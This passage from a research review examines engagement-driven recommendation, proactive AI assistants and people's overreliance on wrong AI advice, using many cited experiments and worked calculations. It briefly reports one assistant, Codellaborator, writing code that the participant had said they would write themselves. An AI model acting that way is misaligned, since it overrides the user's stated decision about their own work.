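They counted mainly revisits within a week and set w at 1.27 times the weight for a save. For example, if a save has a weight of 1 and other actions are ignored, w is 1.27. A picture of a garden gate might have a 10% chance of being saved and a 1% chance of being saved and revisited, while a picture of a hairstyle might have chances of 9.5% and 2%. The gate would rank higher on saves alone, but when revisits are included, the hairstyle ranks higher, with a score of 0.095 + 1.27 × 0.02 = 0.120 against the gate's 0.100 + 1.27 × 0.01 = 0.113.

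Pinterest tested the change from late April to late June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, active users by 0.10% and total time by 0.39%. The increase in active users is about as small as the effect of IceBreaker's starters on active days. Total time rose about four times as much as active users, so most of the added time came from people staying longer.

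Jiang and colleagues argue that a revisit suggests satisfaction, which makes sense for a ramen recipe that someone saves on Monday and cooks on Thursday. But the change raised saves most in subjects with high predicted revisits, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to lower them in subjects with low predicted revisits, such as finance and health. A person may need to read pension advice only once, while pictures of kitchens are pleasant to look at repeatedly. A system that ranks for return visits can therefore favour content that people enjoy revisiting over content that answers their question the first time.

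People who revisited a saved Pin sooner also used Pinterest on more days over the following month. Jiang and colleagues warn that the quick revisits may not have caused this, because active users would come back sooner anyway. They did not report asking users whether they wanted the extra visits.

### A tempting option that nobody uses

An AI tool might also make people worse off when they resist it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of a junior researcher. In each period, the researcher chooses between a quick project, which gives a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which gives a larger payoff but only in the next period. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but researchers build skill only when they work without it.

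Resisting an immediate reward takes effort. The value of a choice is

immediate payoff − α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff)² + discounted later payoff

where α measures how hard self-control is. The middle term is the cost of resisting temptation, and it depends on the best option available, whether or not the researcher takes it.

Suppose α is 1, the long project is worth 2 after discounting, and an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. The values for one period are:

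| Project | Alone, no AI available | Alone, AI available | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Long | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Without AI, the long project is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.4² = 0.64, so the researcher chooses it. AI raises the best immediate payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. Working alone on the long project now means resisting that larger payoff, which lowers the project's value to 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16.

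An impatient researcher uses AI on the long project, earns 0.96, and stays unskilled. A very patient researcher still works alone, to become skilled and earn 1 in every later period. But when AI is available, the patient researcher switches to the quick project and earns 0.24 in the first period instead of 0.64. AI therefore makes the patient researcher worse off, even though that researcher never uses it.

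AI can also increase learning in this model. This happens, for example, when α is 3.5, the long project is worth 4, and the unskilled researcher succeeds 50% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Without AI, the researcher avoids becoming skilled, because staying unskilled is worth 1.125 a period and being skilled is worth only 1. A skilled researcher is certain to succeed at the quick project, which makes it too hard to resist. With AI, temptation is strong even for the unskilled, and the best AI option is worth 0.9 a period, so a patient researcher prefers to learn and get 1. The researcher becomes more skilled but is still worse off than without AI.

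These results show what could happen under the model's assumptions, and the numbers are only illustrations. The basic model assumes the researcher learns nothing from using AI, which is not true of an assistant that explains its work. The researcher switches to the quick project only if the self-control cost grows faster than the temptation. If the two grew in proportion, unused AI could still make the researcher worse off but would not change which project they chose when working alone. Without a self-control cost, AI could not make the researcher worse off, because they could ignore it.

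Fudenberg and Levine do not model suggestions. In their formula, an option is equally tempting whether it appears on the screen or sits in a menu. A button that says "Build this chart for me" would therefore add temptation only for someone who didn't already know the assistant could do it. In practice, a button beside an empty spreadsheet is probably harder to resist than a feature the user has to remember, but that would need testing.

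### Do recommendations widen choice or take it over?

Personalised nudging means using what a company knows about a person to make one choice more likely, while leaving the others open. The objection is that the company, which has its own goals, decides much of what the person does, even though the person makes every click. In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users and concluded that the design worked against their sense of agency. It encouraged them to watch more than they had planned, and things they might not otherwise have watched.

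A defender of recommendations would call the second of these a benefit, because people can't choose a film they have never heard of. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports evidence that better recommendations widen what people watch. In a field experiment at Netflix, more relevant recommendations raised viewing hours by 0.37%, days with any viewing by 0.21% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. This is better evidence of variety than ByteDance's count of distinct starters, which covered all users together. But more titles may not mean more variety, since ten crime dramas count as ten titles. Time per title also fell by about 0.8%, so people may have abandoned more of what they started.

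Companies also have reason to limit variety. Jiang and colleagues mention that when Pinterest made its recommendations more varied, clicks and saves fell by more than 1%.

A person can have more options and still have less control over which one they end up with, so the objection partly stands even if recommendations widen choice. Before the autoplay experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked programmes to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Netflix turns autoplay on by default, and viewers can turn it off only through a web browser, so many had probably never chosen it.

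One viewer who wanted autoplay back did not want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. Autoplay does what that viewer wants, but it overrides the choice of someone who meant to stop after one episode. The case for an easy off switch is therefore stronger than the case for banning the feature.

### Feeds supply content, while assistants do tasks

A feed can always offer another video, but many of an assistant's tasks end, such as claiming a refund on a television. Extra minutes on a feed are also a fair measure of what the user gives up, whereas an assistant can save time with each use. A rise in active days that would look worrying for a video app might mean, for an assistant, that someone no longer spends evenings doing invoices.

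Allcott and colleagues' survey gives some support to this distinction. People most wanted to cut their time on the six apps in the study, along with games, video streaming and messaging. On average, they wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook but did not want to change their use of email or maps. If assistants are more like maps, heavy use should cause little regret. But people also wanted to use web browsers less, and browsers, like assistants, are used for both work and idle amusement. The comparison with feeds probably fits companion chatbots and endless image editing better than it fits help with tax returns.

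Assistants may also tempt people to avoid effort, a temptation that feeds mostly do not create. A student who means to write her own essay can type one sentence and have the assistant write it in under a minute, and her screen time might even fall. The limit tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would not help her, because it restricts minutes and she wants to restrict a kind of task. She might welcome a setting that stopped the assistant from drafting essays but still let it check her references.

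## Help that arrives unasked during a task

A student who wants to write her own essay can decide whether to ask an assistant for a draft. But an assistant in her word processor could offer text unasked, such as a new opening paragraph that appears in the margin after she stops typing for 20 seconds. Microsoft's Clippy, an animated paperclip in Office, guessed what people were doing in a document and offered to help, and many found it irritating. Researchers have returned to the idea of unrequested help because a language model can read the whole essay and write something that fits it.

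### When the assistant steps in, and how far it goes

An assistant needs information about the task before it can help unasked. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming assistant with access to the user's code, earlier chat messages and error messages. The story-writing tool in *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) also records typing speed, deletions and cursor movements to estimate whether the writer is looking for ideas or revising a sentence. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under strain.

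More data may produce suggestions that fit better. Ten writers testing a story-writing tool opened 20.5% of the suggestions in their text when the tool used their typing behaviour, and 7.4% when it used only the text. With so few people, chance could explain the gap. Yoshida and colleagues also say people might write differently when they know software is recording how they type.

A pause is the easiest trigger to program. The programming assistant offered help after the user had stopped typing for five seconds, and the story-writing tool after 20. But people also pause to think. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) tested six triggers in Codellaborator, an assistant that chats with programmers and edits their code. Participants said they were usually working something out during long pauses, and would rather ask for help themselves if they got stuck.

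People engaged with 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They engaged more often when it stepped in after a clear action, such as pasting in several lines of code (73%) or running the program (67%). When they finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and asked if they needed anything else, and they ignored about half of those messages.

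An assistant can offer help and wait for an answer, or it can act first. Many designs fall somewhere in between. The story-writing tool prepares up to three kinds of suggestion in the background but shows only a dot until the writer clicks to see them. The programming assistant shows a one-line summary, which the user can open to read the proposed code. Codellaborator could write in the user's file without waiting. One participant remembered it asking which of them should write an import statement, a line that loads other code, and then writing it even though the participant had said they would.

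Help is harder to dismiss once the assistant has acted, because a person can ignore a dot with almost no effort but has to notice, understand and undo an edit to reject it. Each time a user didn't respond to a message after a pause, Codellaborator waited 30 seconds longer before sending the next one. Chen and colleagues left out an off switch because they wanted to study how people used the suggestions, but several participants asked for one, or for control over how often suggestions appeared.

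### More finished work, though not always sooner

In the programming experiment, 65 students worked on Python tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions. With every version, their code passed more of the tests that checked it:

| Version | Increase in tests passed | Share of users who preferred it to ordinary chat |
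|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edited file | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

Each gain is uncertain by five or six points, so the differences between the versions may be due to chance. The drop in preference for the third version is clearer. That version could make suggestions every five seconds instead of every 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. Someone idle for the full 20 minutes could have received 1,200 suggestions, up from 180. Participants called it distracting and annoying, although they still got more done with it than with ordinary chat. It also lacked some of the instructions that guided the model's suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

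The comparison overstates the benefit of unasked help, because the ordinary chat assistant had no access to the user's code. One participant called it "pretty useless" for that reason. To isolate the effect of offering help unasked, Chen and colleagues would have needed a chat assistant that could read the code but answered only when asked. Some of the gain probably comes from the suggestions themselves, since another participant "really wasn't sure what to ask for" in the ordinary chat. In the tasks that involved building a small system, 33.3% of students with suggestions wrote their own tests, as instructed, compared with 13.3% of those without.

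Students formally accepted 69 suggestions, of which 18 proposed new functions and 18 fixed hidden bugs. They accepted only one explanation of existing code and one pointer to documentation. This is unsurprising given the 20-minute time limit, and the counts leave out students who opened or copied suggestions without pressing "accept", as most did. But if the pattern holds in ordinary work, people will mostly take help that finishes the task and skip help that might teach them to do it themselves.

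Codellaborator did not save time overall. The 18 computer science students who tried it completed one small project with each of three versions, and took about 17 minutes on average whichever version they had. Pu and colleagues report higher efficiency because people needed less time to interpret each response when the assistant took the initiative. However, they also had many more responses to interpret. Multiplying the two figures and dividing by 18 gives the total for each person:

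| Version | Seconds per response | Responses, all participants | Minutes per person | Disruption, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only when asked | 34.5 | 175 | 5.6 | 1.56 |
| Takes the initiative | 19.8 | 364 | 6.7 | 4.61 |
| Takes the initiative, with a visible cursor and separate threads | 18.7 | 314 | 5.4 | 3.78 |

People spent about as long reading the assistant's contributions whether or not it took the initiative, but they felt more disrupted when it did. The visible cursor, which moved around the file to show what the assistant was doing, may have reduced the disruption, but the fall from 4.61 to 3.78 could be due to chance. Even so, five of the 18 participants said that tools that wait for a request took more effort to use.

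Codellaborator used GPT-4 and the other programming assistant used GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced both. An assistant built on a current model would make better suggestions and could finish more of the work itself, but it would still have to choose when to interrupt.

### Why unasked help can put people off

Help that people didn't ask for can imply that they aren't coping. That implication challenges their view of themselves as capable and independent, causing a discomfort that psychologists call self-threat. This could lead them to refuse useful help.

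Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) compared requested and unrequested help in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, using a vignette experiment, in which people read about a situation and say how they would react. The 92 participants imagined being programmers who were taking longer than usual to build a new feature. In one version, they asked an AI called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator interrupted to say, "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual", and offered to take over.

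People who imagined the unasked offer were less satisfied with the system (3.14 versus 4.23 on a seven-point scale). They also reported losing more confidence in their own competence (4.21 versus 3.45). This loss was larger among people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly.

The loss of confidence accounts for only a small part of the drop in willingness to use the system. After adjusting for differences between participants, the unasked offer lowered intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points. It increased the loss of confidence by 0.86 points, and each point of lost confidence went with a fall of 0.26 points in intention to use:

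0.86 × 0.26 ≈ 0.22

0.22 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 14%

The other 86% must have other causes. In both versions, CoCreator would send the finished code to the whole team without letting the programmer check it. People may accept those terms when the idea is their own but object when the software proposes them. The wording probably matters too, because it tells programmers they are slow, which few people like to hear.

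*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two larger vignette experiments in which full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In the first experiment, with 761 people, the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Unasked help from Taylor raised self-threat by 1.00 point compared with help the person had asked for, while unasked help from ChatGPT raised it by 0.33. Much of that difference arose because people felt more threatened by asking ChatGPT for help than by asking Taylor.

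The second experiment, with 571 people, compared offering help with giving it unasked. In one version, an AI built into PowerPoint offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed. In another, it told the person it had already helped and attached a draft presentation. In a third, the person asked for help.

| Average rating | Person asked | AI offered | AI acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-threat | 2.47 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
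| Willingness to accept the help | 5.38 | 4.88 | 5.08 |
| Likelihood of using the AI in future | 58.7 | 51.5 | 55.6 |

Help was no less threatening when the assistant waited for permission. The gap of 0.09 between offering and acting has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, so a moderate difference could exist, but there is no evidence here that asking first solves the problem. By the time the person can say no, they have already read a message suggesting that they need help. The version that acted also had the advantage of providing a finished draft.

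Harari and Amir found that people who felt more threatened were less willing to use the AI, and concluded that threat helps explain the drop in willingness. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because they didn't assign people to feel threatened. Someone who disliked the pop-up might have rated it badly on every question.

If people behave as they say they would, unasked help could make dependence less likely by putting them off the assistant, though some would also miss help they would have benefited from. But a loss of confidence might make dependence more likely later. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people who became less sure of themselves relied on AI more. A programmer who is repeatedly told that he is slow might turn the assistant off, or he might come to believe it and hand over the next task without trying.

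### Control and ownership of the work

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) looked at whether people feel less in control when an assistant speaks first. They showed 28 people a deliberately repetitive feed of posts from the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu. About 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion.

Half of the participants saw a button after scrolling past about 20 posts. Tapping it brought up a comment on what they had been seeing, with options such as more travel posts or a surprise. Nothing changed until they chose one, and then only 20–30% of the posts changed at each refresh. The other half had a chat panel that used the same language model but displayed only "How can I help you?"

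| | Assistant spoke first | User spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds until the first unfamiliar kind of post | 89 | 247 |
| Categories viewed in 15 minutes | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceived control, 1–7 | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| Sense of agency, 1–7 | 5.43 | 4.07 |

People found new kinds of post sooner and saw more of them when the assistant offered help unasked, and they didn't report feeling less in control. But with 14 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about half a point in feelings of control to a gain of a full point.

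The higher score for agency is statistically clearer, but it partly measures whether people understood why the system recommended the posts, which was one of its three questions. The assistant that spoke first had just described their feed to them, so they had good reason to say yes.

Only one version offered options to click, so the two differed in more than who spoke first. Seven people, half of the chat group, did not open the panel in the first five minutes. Four said they didn't know what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. A chat panel with the same options and a more obvious icon might have closed much of the gap. The assistant was also very unobtrusive, as people had to tap a button before it said anything. In earlier interviews, Xie and Qi asked 12 people about an assistant that commented after every refresh, and one person compared it to someone looking over their shoulder.

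People may care more about control when they are making something of their own. Yoshida and colleagues had 11 engineers write two short stories each, spending 20–25 minutes per story. For one story, the tool made suggestions after pauses and whenever the writer pressed a help button. For the other, writers had to type requests into a chat. The engineers rated the first version higher for letting them express themselves, and did not report a significant loss of ownership. One said the story was still theirs because they had chosen what to accept and fixed "the weird parts".

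Eleven people are too few to rule out a modest loss, and participants expressed more discomfort in the interviews than in their ratings. One writer called the tool "meddlesome" but liked knowing that it was working in the background. Another welcomed help with phrasing but felt that unasked ideas for themes invaded their territory. Some felt that the dot put them under time pressure.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest that unasked suggestions may protect writers' sense of ownership because they are easy to reject. Someone who has spent two minutes writing a request may feel obliged to use the answer, while a suggestion that took no effort to get is easy to discard. They did not test this idea. Unasked suggestions can also be easy to accept, and in another writing experiment, people who accepted more suggestions felt less in control.

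In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to outline two stories online, with 45 minutes for each. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing led the experiment. For one story, the writers received suggestions as finished sentences, which they could add with a click. For the other, the suggestions were questions about where the plot might go, which they could "like" but not insert. A second person secretly chose and sent the suggestions, usually from a list that a language model had written. This person could see the writer's face and screen and hear them thinking aloud.

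Writers reported more control and a stronger sense of ownership with the questions. They also thought the questions had done more to improve their writing skills, though nobody tested how well they wrote unaided. But they found the questions more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. Someone who only wants a finished outline may be better off with the sentences.

Neither result shows whether unasked help increases or reduces control overall, because every writer received it for both stories. Yin and colleagues also found that people typed about 20% faster than usual after a suggestion. But the helpers often sent suggestions when a writer was stuck, and a stuck writer will usually speed up again eventually, even without help.

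To explain why some writers felt in control even when the AI contributed a lot, Yin and colleagues calculated a measure of inspiration for each story:

inspiration = new vocabulary in the writer's text ÷ similarity of the text to the suggestions

Suppose two writers both score 6 for new vocabulary. One follows the suggestions closely, with a similarity of 6, and gets an inspiration score of 1. The other takes ideas from them but goes in a different direction, with a similarity of 2, and gets an inspiration score of 3. Writers with higher inspiration scores tended to report both more control and a larger contribution from the AI. This fits the idea that a suggestion harms a writer's sense of ownership less when it prompts the writer's own thinking. The measure is crude, though, since a writer could raise it by filling a story with unusual words.

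Codellaborator, which could edit the work directly, drew stronger complaints about ownership. One programmer said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Half of the participants became reviewers and left much of the coding to the assistant, and one of them noticed paying less attention to what it wrote. Another participant did not mind, because many people write and change the code in a company, so it made little difference who typed it.

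### Waiting for help to appear

Liu and colleagues ran the study closest to the question of dependence. They tracked the skin conductance and mouse movements of 32 people answering general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, the system offered an explanation. The researchers compared this with help given at deliberately wrong moments and at random. Participants got 41% of answers right at baseline, 62% with well-timed help, 51% with deliberately mistimed help and 55% with randomly timed help.

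Thirty of the 32 people said the offers didn't disrupt them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which often fewer than 10% of people taking a survey asked for optional explanations. Unasked help can therefore reach people who would otherwise have kept struggling.

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had started to expect the help. One said it appeared less often in a later block of questions, "so I kept waiting for it". Another was frustrated by waiting for help that never came. A third had felt relaxed in one block because "I knew the AI would help me anyway". Liu and colleagues see a risk that people will put off using their own judgement in the hope that the system will step in.

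These remarks suggest that people may rely on an assistant to detect when they need help, as well as to find the answer. A student who waits for a hint before deciding whether she understands a question may get less practice at judging that for herself. The expectation of help formed within just one session.

A more ordinary explanation, however, is that the help seems to have appeared only when the system offered it, so anyone who wanted something explained had little choice but to wait. If there had been a help button, they might have pressed it instead. The study also deliberately mistimed the help in two conditions, which would frustrate anyone who had just seen it work well.

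Liu and colleagues did not count how many people waited or for how long, and the time people took did not differ significantly between conditions. They also did not test whether anyone became worse at answering alone, or wanted to stop waiting and couldn't. When asked about future systems, 22 participants preferred help that came unasked and three wanted more say over when it appeared. The preference for unasked help is understandable, since participants had just given more correct answers when help was well timed, but it could also make a habit of waiting easier to form.

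### Why the results point in different directions

People who imagined unasked help after reading a vignette were put off by it, while most of those who received it in experiments liked it. Someone reading a vignette sees the interruption but never finds out whether the help is useful. In the programming experiment, a student who felt slightly insulted by a suggestion could open it and discover that it fixed a bug. But people in laboratory studies volunteered to try a new tool, and their jobs don't depend on the result. An employee whose manager can see the screen might react more like the people who read the vignettes. Researchers could test this by having the same people imagine a system first and then use it at work.

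How much of the work is left for the person may matter more than whether the assistant asks permission. In the PowerPoint vignettes, offering help and acting without asking showed no detectable difference in self-threat. In the Tsinghua experiment, people felt more in control when the assistant suggested questions than when it suggested finished sentences, though both kinds of suggestion required a click. A student who accepts an offer to write the whole essay has less left to do than one whose assistant marks an unclear paragraph without asking.

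How much people care about being good at the task probably matters too. The vignettes described professional work that others would judge. The engineers who wrote stories were mostly new to fiction, and an experienced novelist might feel much more threatened by the same tool. Few people pride themselves on choosing posts from a feed. In the programming experiment, beginners and advanced Python users gained about equally, but the comparison is weak because only 9% of the 65 students were beginners.

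All of these studies were short, and most people used each system for less than an hour. That is too little time for irritation to fade, habits to form or skills to decline. Some of Codellaborator's testers already used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, and had adapted how they used it. One turned it off when he wanted to concentrate and on when he needed ideas. Another had learned to ignore its suggestions except when the work was repetitive.

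## Accepting wrong advice

A programmer who ignores most of Copilot's suggestions still has to judge the ones he reads, and some will be wrong. Advice that appears by default may be harder to judge than advice he asks for, because it often appears before he has formed his own view. When he asks, he has at least noticed a problem and put it into words.

But unsolicited advice can also annoy people into resisting it. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani cite an experiment in which people chose the better product 23% more often when experts recommended a worse one. People who ask for advice may already be inclined to follow it.

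### Counting the wrong recommendations people accept

The usual measure of overreliance is a simple share:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations given

This measure includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter version counts only questions the person first answered correctly, so every acceptance replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

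Suppose someone answers ten questions, sees an assistant's answer to each, and can then change their own. The assistant is right on six.

| Question | Assistant | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4–6 | Right | Wrong | Right, after switching |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong, after switching |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 9 | Wrong | The same wrong answer | Unchanged |
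| 10 | Wrong | A different wrong answer | The assistant's wrong answer |

This person accepts three of the four wrong recommendations, so the usual measure gives 75%. Their first answer is right on questions 7 and 8, and they switch away from it on one of the two, so the stricter measure gives 50%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a measure between these two, which counts only the wrong recommendations that differ from the first answer, whether or not that answer was right. There are three of these, and the person switches on two, which gives 67%.

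The person also ends up agreeing with the assistant on nine questions out of ten. Someone who accepted nine correct recommendations would have the same agreement rate, so the rate doesn't show overreliance by itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about several common measures, including how often people switch to the AI's answer.

A high acceptance rate can still be a warning if the assistant's accuracy is known. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes one test, which checks whether people accept advice more often than it is right. In the example, the assistant was right six times out of ten, so anyone who accepted nine recommendations must have accepted at least three wrong ones. Passing the test proves little, though, because someone who accepted only six could have taken all four wrong ones and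 two of the right ones.

Overreliance can also occur when advice helps on balance. The person in the example answered five questions correctly alone and seven with the assistant, but would have answered eight correctly by ignoring its advice on question 7.

The stricter measure requires people to answer before they see the advice, a procedure Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Its drawback is that answering first makes people think about the question, whereas many assistants show their advice straight away. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who see wrong advice with a randomly chosen group who see none. The comparison shows how much the advice reduced the number of right answers, but not which people it led to a wrong answer. Most of this research also uses questions with set answers, as Welzel and Vincent (2026) note in *Overreliance in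 Writing Tasks*. It is harder to say what counts as accepting wrong advice about an essay.

### Choosing a worse product because a shop recommends it

Banker and Khetani asked 157 people to choose a portable charger from a set of six. Two were the same as others in the set except that they cost more or had a smaller capacity, so nobody had a good reason to pick them. Some participants answered questions about their habits and then saw recommendations supposedly based on their answers. The researchers had actually decided at random whether to recommend the better chargers or the worse ones.

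When the site recommended the worse chargers, 49% of people chose one, compared with 9% when it made no recommendations and 8% when it recommended the better chargers. The people who chose a worse charger were less confident in their decision than the others, so some may have followed the recommendation despite doubts.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, people followed bad recommendations about as often when each charger had two features to compare as when it had nine. In a third experiment, half of the participants chose a pair of headphones before they saw a recommendation. Of those who then saw a bad recommendation, 77% had first chosen the better pair, but only 60% chose it in the end. Choosing first gave no detectable protection, although with 143 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

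Banker and Khetani think people defer to an algorithm because they believe it has more information about the product than they do. In another experiment, people with little practice at making a medical choice followed an algorithm more often when the researchers described it as highly developed. An article warning about false information online did not reduce bad choices overall.

These experiments predate ChatGPT, but recommending a charger is much like an assistant making a suggestion while someone shops. The experiments show that default advice can mislead people about half the time, even when the better option is clearly visible. Participants didn't have to ask for a recommendation, so the results don't show whether asking would have made them more careful.

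### Making people ask, wait or answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that included advice on request. It tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgements so that people think harder. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

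Some versions showed the AI's suggestion at once. The three forcing versions made people click a button to see it, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong:

| | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong choice | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
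| Forcing versions | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse than those without AI. Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the questions either: people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have cost something when the AI was right. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, the averages imply these accuracies on the other three-quarters:

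shown at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 72%

forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67%

People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. They also found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives companies a reason not to adopt those designs.

In their 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The click may have helped as much as the wait, or very little. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless lists advice on demand among the designs that earlier work had shown to reduce overreliance. The 2021 experiment supports that claim only for the three designs taken together.

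Later results on having people answer before they see advice are less encouraging. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people followed wrong advice about as often when they saw it after making an initial decision as when they saw ordinary advice. The advice shown after the initial decision also compared the AI's choice with an alternative, so timing was not the only difference.

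Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 of their participants answer first. The participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong about half the time on reasoning questions from an American law school admission test. The table covers the cases in which the advice differed from the first answer:

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice ignored |
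|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Argument given, answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both made people follow less wrong advice, but people also seem to have ignored more right advice. The plain reminder improved the balance between the two most, but no version improved it when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day. People rated all three altered versions as less helpful than the ordinary advice. In the bean task, working out the unstated answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their time on the question.

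Giving people more information has not reliably helped them tell right AI advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer displays changed how often people followed an AI, but not how well they made this distinction. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

Leaving out the AI's verdict may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which one version of the assistant showed only search results and evidence. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without the assistant, a difference that could be chance. An assistant could also suggest sources to a writer unprompted without giving its own verdict.

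Help that works only when the AI is right is not necessarily overreliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one kind of AI assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, with no clear change on those it got wrong, and treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people were right 24.6% of the time with assistance and 19.3% of the time alone, so there is no evidence that the AI's errors made them less accurate.

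The effects also differ between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition (how much someone enjoys mental effort) and concluded that forcing helped high scorers most. That holds for the complete task, which required both picking the ingredient and choosing a good replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% correct among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among the rest. High scorers also liked the forcing versions less than ordinary advice, while the rest showed no clear preference.

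Experts may be somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong too, compared with 75.5% of the online workers'. That measure includes mistakes people would have made anyway, so part of the gap may come from the tutors' knowledge of teaching.

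### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most of these tests required an answer, but in ordinary life people can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that allowed this. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any of them blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so its advice was rarely worth following.

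In the first four experiments, people had to request the advice. In the first, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask for AI advice. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average. Those who could consult it averaged 76, although they were right about a third as often as those without AI.

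In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question. The design otherwise matched that of the fourth experiment, so the two are the best pair to compare. In both, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | On request, no stakes | On request, stakes | Automatic, no stakes | Automatic, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
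| Declined to answer, without AI | 32% | 41% | 35% | 39% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 2% | 8% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 11% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

People almost stopped saying "I don't know" under both arrangements. They were also right less often than people without AI, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

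Accuracy was slightly lower when advice appeared automatically than when people had to ask for it, but this may not mean that people follow default advice less critically. When nothing was at stake, people who had to ask did so for 88% of the questions. They probably skipped the advice mostly on questions they could answer, and wrong advice shown automatically on those questions could account for the whole gap. The researchers also recruited separate samples for the two experiments instead of randomly assigning people to automatic or requested advice. The groups without AI had similar results in both experiments, so the comparison has some value, but it can't establish what caused a difference of a few points.

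Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, the average number of requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and people with AI declined more questions and got more right. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined to answer, but found no evidence of this.

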